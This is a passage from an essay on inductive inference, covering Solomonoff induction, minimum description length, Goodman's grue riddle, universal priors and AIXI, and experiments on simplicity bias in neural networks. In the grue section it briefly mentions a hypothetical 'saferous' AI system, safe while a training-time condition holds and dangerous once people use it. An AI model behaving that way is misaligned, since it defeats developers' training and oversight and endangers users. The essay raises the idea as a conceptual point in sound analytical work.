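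These results are a smaller obstacle to practical prediction than they sound. Legg shows that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all large n. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits so far. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore so slow to compute that nobody is likely to encounter one. But the short program is also too slow to use, since after only 100 digits it would have to carry out about 6 × 10^60 steps.

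### Can an incomputable ideal guide practice?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that we can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that relying on approximation undermines their answer to another objection, that the universal prior depends on the choice of programming language. The standard answer is that the predictions from different languages almost surely converge as data accumulate.

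The convergence theorem requires the two priors to assign probability zero to the same events. True Solomonoff priors do, but computable approximations need not. By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, a predictor that treats every digit as a fair coin toss gives probability zero to an endless run of 0s, whereas another might be certain of it. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) which implies that two such predictors may move towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then we would be assuming something about the world beyond its being computable. So defenders can appeal to either convergence or approximation, but not both.

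One could reply that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one, and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting its probabilities. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have such a prior, since a physical system can presumably represent and act on only a computable one.

A more common defence is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise treat a version of it that accounts for what the learner already knows as the formal optimum for a learner with unlimited computing power. Sterkenburg replies that "approximate the ideal" is very weak advice. For any computable method, we can design a programming language and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation. Any approximation also loses the universality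 that made the ideal attractive.

Sterkenburg's objection is strong, but the proof of the regret bound still works for any list of rules, including a short one that we can compute. For example, a forecaster who gives equal weights to 1,000 computable methods will never do more than about 10 bits worse than the best of them. Schurz's meta-induction offers the same kind of guarantee.

### Minimum description length and speed priors

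The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from the late 1970s, selects a single rule instead of combining the predictions of many. The selected rule minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the data with the rule's help.

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Describing the results takes 1,000 bits under the rule "fair coin". An efficient code takes about 469 bits under the rule "90 per cent heads", because it gives common results short codes. If specifying the figure of 90 per cent takes 10 additional bits, the total is 479, so the biased-coin rule gives the shorter description. With 9 heads in 10 tosses, the totals are 10 bits for the fair coin and about 15 for the biased one, so the fair-coin rule gives the shorter description until there are more data.

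The principle is computable if we restrict ourselves to codes we can work with. Legg describes it as a computable approximation to Solomonoff induction, but notes that it is only as general as the available compression methods and needs considerably more data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends the idea to transformers, with the aim of finding description-length measures that become optimal as resources grow. As part of this, it constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine within given resource limits.

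Another way to make the prior computable is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. In Levin's version, a program's penalty is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the time adds as much as one more bit. A 20-bit program that takes 2^40 steps is therefore penalised more (60) than a 45-bit program that takes 2^10 steps (55). In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber used a similar trade-off to define a *speed prior* for prediction. Putnam's argument applies to it, as it does to any computable predictor. But computing the sequence that defeats the predictor requires running the predictor at every step, so the predictor may still do well on sequences that are quicker to compute.

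Computable predictions can still be slow, as Legg's short program shows. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that we can predict sequences efficiently if we can efficiently estimate *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to get neural networks to learn the vote from examples. They ran random bits as programs on a universal machine and recorded the output. To keep this finite, they limited program length, the number of steps and output length. They trained the networks to predict each output symbol from the symbols before it, using log loss. The training data doesn't include the programs, but short programs come up more often in random bits, so the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the weighted vote with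 these limits applied.

Most random programs do nothing interesting. The researchers generated 137 times as many interesting programs by changing how they sampled them, and they proved that a change of this kind keeps the prior universal under mild conditions. Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on data from these programs transferred what they had learned to other tasks.

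The researchers also trained networks on a simpler family of random sources, for which the best possible predictor is known. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time) both matched that predictor. This is good evidence that training can produce a network that weighs many hypotheses correctly, but these sources are far simpler than arbitrary programs. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a network large enough to represent the vote. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) also samples from a universal machine fed with random bits, but its machines halt after printing a finite string, while those used by Grau-Moya and colleagues can go on printing.

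A trained network only approximates the vote. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) examine how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the network's expected log loss, averaged over all sources according to their prior weights, exceeds that of the exact mixture by η bits. On a source of weight w, the exact mixture has a total squared error of order log(1/w). The network's error can be larger by an amount of order η/w, and Li and Teng prove that this bound cannot be improved in general.

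A network can be very wrong about rare sequences while barely raising its average loss. For example, suppose the beginning of a sequence has a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, under the mixture, and the network is changed to predict the next 10,000 digits after that beginning by tossing a coin. This adds at most one bit of loss per digit, but only about one time in a million, so the average loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. On the sequence itself, each of the 10,000 predictions has a squared error of one half, for a total of 5,000. If the sequence has a 20-bit program, the exact method's total squared error would be at most about 14.

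However, the additional error is only of order η when averaged over sources according to the prior. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain how a model can score well on benchmarks and still fail badly in rare situations. Their theorem shows that such failures can occur despite a low average loss, but it does not show that ordinary training produces them.

They also bound the error when the sources in use have different weights from those in training. If no source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is at most of order log C + Cη. For a user who works only on a task that made up a millionth of the training data, C is a million, so with η = 0.01, Cη is 10,000. Adding synthetic examples until the task makes up 1 per cent of the data reduces C to 100 and Cη to 1, if η stays the same.

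## Simple in which language?

The universal prior weights each rule by the length of its program, and that length depends on the programming language. The doubling rule got 1,024 times the weight of the circle rule because the example assumed a language in which the doubling rule's program is ten bits shorter. A language built for geometry might reverse the order. So anyone who uses simplicity to choose between rules that fit the data equally well has to choose a language first. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same problem with ordinary words.

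### Grue and bleen

Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to think that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that all the men in the room are. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so we can't use grammar to tell the good one from the bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* uses these examples to introduce the "new riddle of induction", the question of why only some generalisations gain support from their instances.

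Goodman showed how hard the question is with two invented words. With the year 2100 as the cut-off, a thing is

- *grue* if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or nobody does and it is blue;
- *bleen* if someone examines it before 2100 and it is blue, or nobody does and it is green.

Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they disagree about emeralds not examined before 2100. The first predicts that those emeralds are green, and the second that they are blue. The second doesn't require any stone to change colour, because an emerald examined today can stay green for ever and still be grue.

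It is tempting to dismiss "grue" because its definition mentions a date. Carnap suggested a test of this kind, which excludes words whose definitions refer to a particular time or place. But suppose people grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They would have to define ours, and for them a thing is

- *green* if someone examines it before 2100 and it is grue, or nobody does and it is bleen;
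- *blue* if someone examines it before 2100 and it is bleen, or nobody does and it is grue.

In their language, the definition of "green" includes a date. The two pairs of definitions mirror each other exactly, so Carnap's test gives opposite results depending on which words we start with.

Ebtekar and colleagues coin a similar word for AI training. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the system, and let "saferous" mean safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Developers who train a system on safe responses also train it on saferous ones.

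Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, thinks that the riddle adds less than it seems to. People already knew that past patterns can continue in many ways. Goodman added an argument that no account of induction can choose between the continuations, but this argument needs the symmetry between "grue" and "green" to be perfect, which it rarely is in practice. Chemists trace the colour of emeralds to small amounts of chromium, and nothing they know about chromium singles out the year 2100. To restore the symmetry, a sceptic would have to rewrite the chemistry with the same date in it. That makes "grue" a much weaker objection to predictions about the colour of emeralds, but it doesn't help with the universal prior, because changing the programming language can change the length of every description at once.

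### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own answer relies on how people have used words in the past. A word becomes *entrenched* when people use it in many predictions, and "green" has a far longer record than "grue". If two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched words. A new word can get some entrenchment from an older one it derives from.

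This describes well how people choose, but it doesn't explain why emeralds in 2100 should be the colour that English speakers' habits lead them to expect. A community that had always made predictions with "grue" would have an equally entrenched word, and would be equally justified in expecting blue emeralds. Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, also judged the theory inadequate as a solution. Goodman would not have considered the missing justification a fault. He took Hume to have shown that nobody can justify induction from outside, and thought the same was true of deduction. In both cases, people adjust their rules and their judgements about particular inferences until the two agree, and Goodman held that this is all the justification anyone can ask for. Even if he was right, entrenchment gives the speakers of the two languages no way to settle their disagreement.

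In the 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine proposed that predictions should use words that pick out real kinds of thing. "Green" is such a word and "grue" is not, because green things resemble one another more than grue things do. People are born with a sense of similarity, and Quine thought that natural selection had fitted it to the world, because creatures that generalised badly tended to die before they had offspring. The main objection is that selection has tested this sense only on the past. An animal that expects green and one that expects grue behave identically until 2100, so they would have survived equally well. Quine admitted to using science to support the habits that science depends on, but didn't think that philosophy could justify them any better.

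### The invariance theorem

Programming languages differ from colour words in one helpful way. A *universal* language can imitate any other, and this limits how far two of them can disagree. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A and K_B are the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages. To prove it, write an interpreter for B as a program in A. Placing the interpreter in front of any B program gives an A program that does the same thing, so A never needs more additional bits than the interpreter has. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

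The constant c matters less for longer sequences. If c is 1,000 bits, two languages can disagree about the complexity of a million-digit sequence by at most a thousandth of a bit per digit. By the same argument, the total log losses of their universal predictors also differ by at most c. In this sense, prediction works in any universal language, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

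Sterkenburg points out that the constant becomes negligible if we fix the two languages first and then let the sequence grow. But if we fix the sequence first, someone can then choose a language that makes the sequence's complexity differ by as much as they like. For example, we can build a new language from the old one in which the program 1 runs the circle rule, and 0 followed by a program in the old language runs that program.

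| Rule | Bits in the old language | Bits in the new language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting upwards | 18 | 19 |
| Doubling | 20 | 21 |
| Circle rule | 30 | 1 |

The length of any rule's shortest description differs by at most 29 bits between the two languages, so the invariance theorem holds with c = 29. But changing the language reverses which number is more likely to follow 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If doubling and the circle rule are the only candidates left, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of 32 under the old language and 1,048,576 to 1 in favour of 31 under the new one.

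If the next term is 32, the new language's predictor loses 20 bits on that one prediction. After that, the two predictors give the same predictions, because 32 rules out the circle rule and every other program is just one bit longer than before, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. But the designer of the language decides when this loss happens. If the one-bit program ran "double for a million terms, then print zeros" instead, the predictions would differ just as sharply, but only after a million terms. For a sample of any size, some universal language strongly favours a rule that fits the whole sample and then predicts wrongly.

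Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these universal predictors, there are some sequences on which their probabilities never converge. The limit on their total difference allows this because they can alternate forever, each predicting slightly better in turn.

### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter use a simple method to construct badly behaved universal priors. They start with any universal prior, keep a small share of its weight, and give the rest to any computable hypothesis. The result is still universal. If the original prior keeps 0.1 per cent of the weight, the guarantees weaken by only about 10 bits, even though 99.9 per cent of the weight is now on an arbitrarily chosen hypothesis.

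The share can also be much smaller. Suppose the original prior keeps only 2^(−1,000,000) of the weight and the rest goes to "every digit is a fair coin toss". This predictor would treat roughly the first million digits as coin tosses even if all of them were 0. It would eventually learn the pattern, in line with the theory, but it would be useless to anyone with less than about a million digits of data.

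The consequences are worse for a system that acts. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that uses a universal prior to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable way of behaving, such as "always press the left button", Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that keeps AIXI doing it. This prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent presses left but gives no further reward once the agent presses anything else. While the agent presses left, this world looks exactly like the ordinary one, so the agent never gets evidence against it and its weight never falls. The agent keeps pressing left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

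If "almost no reward" means 1 per cent of the maximum, running an ordinary program in the dogmatic language takes only about seven additional bits. A small constant therefore does not protect an agent. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted digit, a dogmatic prior could make AIXI follow a method that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing. A pure predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it guessed, while an agent never sees what would have happened if it had chosen a different action.

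One response is to look for a natural language that excludes such tricks. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried this in 2010. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and asked how often each machine would come up in the long run, but no stable set of frequencies exists. We could instead accept only languages with short interpreters in some reference language, but then we would have to choose the reference language. Sterkenburg thinks arguments for a preferred machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

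### Every prior is a simplicity prior in some code

We can always choose a prior's weights first and then find description lengths to match them. Suppose four rules have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. We can give them the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111, which have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, so each extra bit halves the weight, as in Solomonoff's prior. In general, a rule of weight w gets a code word of log₂(1/w) bits, rounded up. A person who is nearly certain that all emeralds are grue can therefore claim to prefer simple hypotheses, because the code built from their weights describes the grue hypothesis in one bit.

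Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" can become a catch-all term for any preference. Sterkenburg argues that advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity is empty until someone specifies which codes are legitimate. Universal priors are also less closely tied to simplicity than they seem. Sterkenburg shows that replacing the fair coin tosses behind Solomonoff's prior with any of many other computable sources of random bits, such as a biased coin, gives exactly the same family of priors across all universal machines. With a biased coin, a program's probability depends on which bits it contains as well as how many. The guarantees still hold because they require only a positive weight on every candidate.

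### Simplicity relative to what the learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for a neutral language. They start from Schurz's idea that a learner needs to compete only with methods that are *accessible* to it. A method can be accessible because it is simple, such as "always predict 1", or because it is well established, such as a standard software package. A method with next year's sports results written into it is inaccessible, so it is acceptable for a learner to do worse than that method.

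Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible information is by the length of the shortest string that points to it. Someone can pass on *Hamlet* by typing out the play, sending a compressed file, or giving a one-line download command. For a recipient who knows where to find the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. They call everything that a learner can consult its *information vantage point*. Formally, this is a universal computer with an additional tape, q, which programs can read. The tape might hold a copy of the World Wide Web.

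Their predictor, M^q, is Solomonoff's weighted vote among programs that can read q. A rule gets a large weight if a short program can assemble it from what is on the tape. If the tape holds interpreters for many languages, a program can use any of them by including a short pointer to it, so the original choice of language matters much less. Adding more to the tape doesn't always help, because the pointers can get longer too. The library in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" contains every possible 410-page book, so directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself.

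The main theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor whose code is p, on any data x:

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + constant.

Here I(p : x) is the information about x that p adds to q. It is the number of bits by which the loss of M^q would fall if p were also on the tape. The proof needs three steps:

1. Put p on the tape next to q. A short, fixed instruction can now tell the computer to run the rival's code, so the improved predictor's loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant.
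2. By definition, the loss of M^q is I(p : x) bits higher than the improved predictor's.
3. The loss of M^q therefore exceeds the rival's by at most I(p : x) plus the constant.

Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses and the tape holds no information about them. M^q loses about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code contains the first 300 results loses about 700, so its advantage is exactly the information it started with. If another rival has a million bits of irrelevant code, the older bound, which depends on the length of the rival's program, allows it an advantage of up to a million bits, while the new bound allows almost none.

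A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. If a program of r bits reads the tape, tosses coins and writes the code for a new predictor, that code adds on average at most about r bits of information about the data. The chance of exceeding that limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues also apply the limit to human engineers, assuming that all physical processes, including those in brains, are computable. On that assumption, an engineer who knows only what is on the tape can't expect to design a predictor much better than M^q.

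### What the theorem assumes

The predictor M^q is incomputable, so the theorem compares real rivals with an ideal that nobody can run. Ebtekar and colleagues set aside the trade-off between data and computing time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any existing system comes close to M^q, and a practical method may well be the best available.

The constant also brings back part of the language problem, because it depends on the original computer and could be enormous if that computer is badly chosen. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on a reference computer with short interpreters for the machines in their proofs. This seems workable, but it is a convention that the theorem doesn't supply.

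The bound also assumes log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If the predictor must instead name the next digit and we count its mistakes, a sequence like Putnam's makes it wrong every time. The bound then fails, because either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of the same digits right, and neither rule contains any special information. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because constructing it requires the incomputable predictor itself. That is plausible, but they leave a general bound for other kinds of loss to future work.

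Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem limits only how far M^q can fall behind its rivals. As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that M^q will predict well. Like Solomonoff's original method, M^q does nearly as well on average as any predictor could if the data come from a computable process with a short description. For M^q, that description must be short when written from the vantage point. Nothing guarantees that the process has such a description, because the learner's situation limits which methods it can use but doesn't limit which processes can generate the data.

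The probability M^q assigns to the next digit also depends on how it receives its past data. If it has predicted a long run of 0s one digit at a time, the probability it assigns to a 1 falls towards zero as the run grows. If the run is already on the tape and M^q starts predicting only after it, that probability never falls below a fixed positive value, however long the run, because the short program "print 1" has not yet made a wrong prediction.

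With few data, the theorem is compatible with opposite predictions. Suppose an English speaker and a grue speaker each have an ideal predictor on the last day of 2099, and each predictor gives the other speaker's rule odds of one in a million. The first new emerald of 2100 is green, so the grue speaker's predictor loses about 20 bits more than the English speaker's. By the theorem's definition, ignoring the constant, the English predictor's code contained about 20 bits of information about that emerald. If the emerald had been blue, the grue predictor's code would have contained them instead, and nobody could have known the day before which code did.

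## Do neural networks prefer simple rules?

To build a neural network, an engineer chooses an architecture, sets the weights to random numbers and trains the network by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. The engineer never writes down a prior, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether this procedure favours some of the rules that fit the data over others.

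### Networks that can learn nonsense

Networks might generalise because something limits their capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave a random label to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so a ship might be labelled a frog. Then they trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the correct labels.

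An image network called Inception, with about 1.6 million weights, learned all the random labels. It got 9.78 per cent of new pictures right, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also fitted its training data perfectly, but got 85.75 per cent of new pictures right. Even a plain network with one hidden layer fitted 99.34 per cent of the random labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, Inception fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

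This is a serious problem for capacity bounds. The runs with true and random labels used the same class of rules, number of examples and training method. With random labels, training and test accuracy differed by about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on what the two runs shared must allow for a gap that large, so it can't guarantee a smaller one for the true labels.

Engineers also use *regularisers*, techniques meant to discourage overfitting, such as *weight decay*, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Regularisers didn't explain the difference either. Turning off weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 86.03 to 85.75 per cent. Adding randomly cropped copies of the pictures helped more, raising it to 89.31 per cent, but the network generalised fairly well without either technique. With regularisers on, Inception could still fit about 90 per cent of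 the random ImageNet labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues call this combination of a perfect fit and good predictions *benign interpolation*. In classical statistics, a perfect fit is a warning sign of overfitting. This holds for small models, whose test error typically falls and then rises as they grow. But once a model has many more weights than there are examples, its test error falls again, which researchers call *double descent*. A plausible explanation is that a model with barely enough weights to fit the data can do so in only a few ways, while a much larger model can do so in many, so the outcome depends on which of them training favours.

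### Counting the rules that random weights produce

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network small enough that they could count its rules. It has seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. One possible rule is "yes if at least four of the seven inputs are yes". The inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so we can write any rule as a string of 128 answers. That makes 2^128 rules, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

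The researchers drew the weights of an untrained network at random, recorded its 128 answers, and repeated this up to ten billion times. Some rules came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all rules were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the probability of a rule is inversely proportional to its rank. Under the fitted formula, the most common rule has a probability of about 1.1 per cent, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion samples can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude.

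The researchers measured simplicity with *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which uses the same idea as common file compressors. It goes through the string of answers from left to right and counts how often a new pattern appears. A string of 128 noes scores very low, and a string of coin tosses scores high. All the frequent rules had low complexity. Other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the rule, gave similar results.

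An earlier theorem suggests why. For many processes that turn random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output of estimated complexity K is at most 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the process but not on the output. This bound resembles the universal prior, with random weights in place of random program bits. It implies that any strongly favoured output is simple, but because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that a process is biased.

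These networks were untrained, however, so the result left open whether trained networks generalise because of a preference for simple rules or because of some other property.

### Weakening the preference

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of this preference. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers and a different *activation function*, the formula each neuron applies to its total input. Instead of the usual ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they used the S-shaped function tanh. With tanh, the preference for simple rules weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. The researchers varied the standard deviation of those weights from 1 to 8.

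They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 18 quintillion rules fit any given training set. A learner that picks one at random gets half the test answers right on average, as the no-free-lunch count implies. When the target rule was simple, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Over 1,000 random starts, networks with a spread of 1 usually learned a rule simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 usually learned a more complex one.

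The networks with a spread of 8 still strongly favored simple rules. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest rules were about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule. This wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of rules, which roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If the probability of a rule halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. That is close to what the researchers measured at a spread of 1.

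Suppose the preference is slightly weaker, so that a rule of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K). A particular 120-bit rule is then 2^90 times less likely than a particular 20-bit rule. But there are about 2^100 times as many 120-bit rules as 20-bit rules, so the 120-bit rules as a group are about 1,000 times more likely than the 20-bit rules as a group.

In another test, the researchers discarded every rule above a complexity limit. For the learner that picks fitting rules at random, test error rose steadily as they raised the limit, as the bound for finite classes suggests. For networks with a spread of 1, the error hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the target, because their preference for simple rules made a separate limit on capacity unnecessary.

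Changing the starting weights might also affect training in ways unrelated to simplicity. Mingard and colleagues addressed this worry by calculating how likely each level of complexity would be if someone drew random weights and kept only the networks that fitted the data. This calculation does not involve gradient descent, yet it predicted the main trends in what the trained networks learned. The chance that gradient descent finds a particular fitting rule therefore seems roughly proportional to how often random weights produce that rule.

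The evidence from real images is less direct, because nobody can count the possible rules. The researchers trained similar networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error again rose as the starting weights became more spread out. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks more strongly biased toward simple rules lost much of their advantage.

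Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They don't explain why one successful architecture beats another, which they expect depends heavily on the features networks learn during training. They also couldn't make the preference for simple rules much stronger than it is in ordinary networks, so their experiment shows only the effect of weakening it.

### Redundant weights

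A simple rule may be common among random networks because it leaves most of the weights free to vary. Suppose a network has ten inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, and each weight takes one of 16 values, including 0. Each hidden neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so the network has 1,100 weights, which take 4,400 bits to specify.

A rule that three neurons can compute needs particular values for their 33 weights. The other 97 neurons have no effect if their outgoing weights are 0, whatever their 970 incoming weights are. So only 130 weights, or 520 bits, need the right values, and random weights produce the rule with probability at least 2^(−520). A rule that needs an exact value for every weight has a probability of only about 2^(−3,900), even counting every possible order of the neurons.

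This matters for generalisation. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes theorem to bound the expected error of a network drawn at random from those that fit the data. The bound depends on how likely random weights are to fit the data, not directly on the network's size. If the three-neuron rule supplied the labels, 40,000 examples would guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an expected error below 1 per cent. With the same number of examples, the Occam bound for a description of all 4,400 bits would guarantee only an error below about 7.6 per cent.

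*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) makes a claim of this kind for more general networks. It argues that if a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels, a typical network with random weights that fits them will generalise. *Neural Redshift* (2024) also attributes part of the preference to the architecture, reporting that common architectures have some bias towards slowly varying functions even without gradient descent.

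### Small weights

Gradient descent might add its own preference. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models it leads to solutions with small weights, even without an explicit penalty on large ones. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit, such as (5, 0), (3, 1) or (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so w₂ always moves twice as far as w₁. Starting from (0, 0), the weights can only end at (1, 2). The sum of their squares is 5, the smallest of any solution, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

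Two recent theorems connect small weights to simple rules. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studies ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before. Jacot defines a measure R, which is roughly the total size of the weights, with weights that affect the output more counting for more. We can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections without changing the output by more than ε. The remaining network can be converted into a circuit of about the same size, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, so a small circuit can approximate any network with a small R.

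Small circuits also convert into ResNets with a small R, under some conditions on how smooth the function is. But converting a circuit into a ResNet and back can square its size in the worst case, so a circuit with 1,000 gates might become one with a million. Minimising R therefore guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest circuit's size.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gets a tighter match for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, which lets them run any program. The weights must be multiples of a fixed smallest value. For a rule of Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest possible total weight, measured in units of that value, approaches K / log₂ K as K grows. The logarithm appears because the position of a non-zero weight also carries information, and picking one position out of n takes log₂ n bits. If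 the formula is already accurate at a million bits, a program of that length needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

Both theorems describe the best possible weights, but neither proves that training finds them. Jacot leaves a proof about gradient descent for later work. The random-label experiments are also evidence against weight decay being the main reason networks generalize, since Inception did almost as well without it. However, gradient descent may keep the weights small even without weight decay.

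Musat asked whether random weights in these looped networks favour short programs, as they seem to in the seven-input networks, and the preliminary answer was mostly no. As the network grows, drawing the weights independently produces either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never output anything. The counting results for small networks therefore don't automatically extend to networks that can run any program.

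### Where the preference gets in the way

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned activation functions from data to test whether a preference for simple rules always helps. If it does, the learned functions should favour simple rules. They described each function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, and adjusted those values to improve accuracy on held-out data. During the search they repeatedly trained new networks from different starting weights, so that the function would suit the task and not just one network. They measured a trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rises and falls along straight paths between training examples.

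On four standard image classification datasets, the search gained very little. When it started from ReLU, it found a smooth variant much like GeLU, which engineers already use widely. The researchers then kept the same images but had the network output the class as a number (7 for a handwritten seven, for example) instead of choosing among ten options. ReLU networks did worse at this, and the new activation functions clearly helped. These activations produced more complex functions, and on this version of the task the more complex networks tended to be more accurate.

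Tables of data gave a similar result. Across 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than methods based on decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues suggest that tables often contain abrupt changes. A shop's sales can change greatly from Friday to Saturday, which is a small step in the input, whereas nearly identical photographs seldom belong to different classes. The best level of complexity still varied, and ReLU networks did quite well on some of the tables.

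So the preference for simple rules depends on a design choice that engineers made largely by trial and error on popular tasks, many of them involving images. The preference may suit those tasks partly because engineers kept the designs that worked well on them. Teney and colleagues also found that networks with the same measured complexity can differ in accuracy, which suggests that simplicity is only part of the inductive bias.

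### When more data favours a more complex feature

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply the minimum description length principle to the features that a network uses. If a rule takes L bits to describe and its imperfect predictions waste an average of D bits per label, the total for N examples is L + ND. The switch from a simple rule 1 to a more accurate rule 2 therefore comes at

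N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,300 bits to describe and wastes 0.1 bits per label. The shape rule becomes the better choice after 6,000 examples.

To test this, the researchers trained networks to sort handwritten digits into those below and above 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while its shape was a better one that was harder to learn. In some experiments, the last column of pixels was more informative still, but using it meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. The researchers varied the amount of training data and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one each network relied on.

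As the data grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to the pixel patterns in the other. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts abrupt switches. In the second set, more data made the networks rely less on the digit's shape, the feature that determines the answer.

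The measure of complexity makes a high correlation easier to get. Marty and colleagues estimate L by training a network of the same kind on one feature alone and adding up its extra prediction losses while it learns. A "simple" feature is therefore one that such a network learns from few examples. The experiment is good evidence that we can predict which of two features a network will favour by measuring how quickly a network learns each one separately, but weaker evidence that networks favour rules that are simple by some independent standard.

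### Extending a rule after a mistake

Language models offer another test, because a prompt can be unlike anything in their training data. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial languages that each obey two rules. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The first rule is that the numbers match, and the second is that the a's come first. The prompt bbaab already breaks the second rule, but adding one more a would still satisfy the first.

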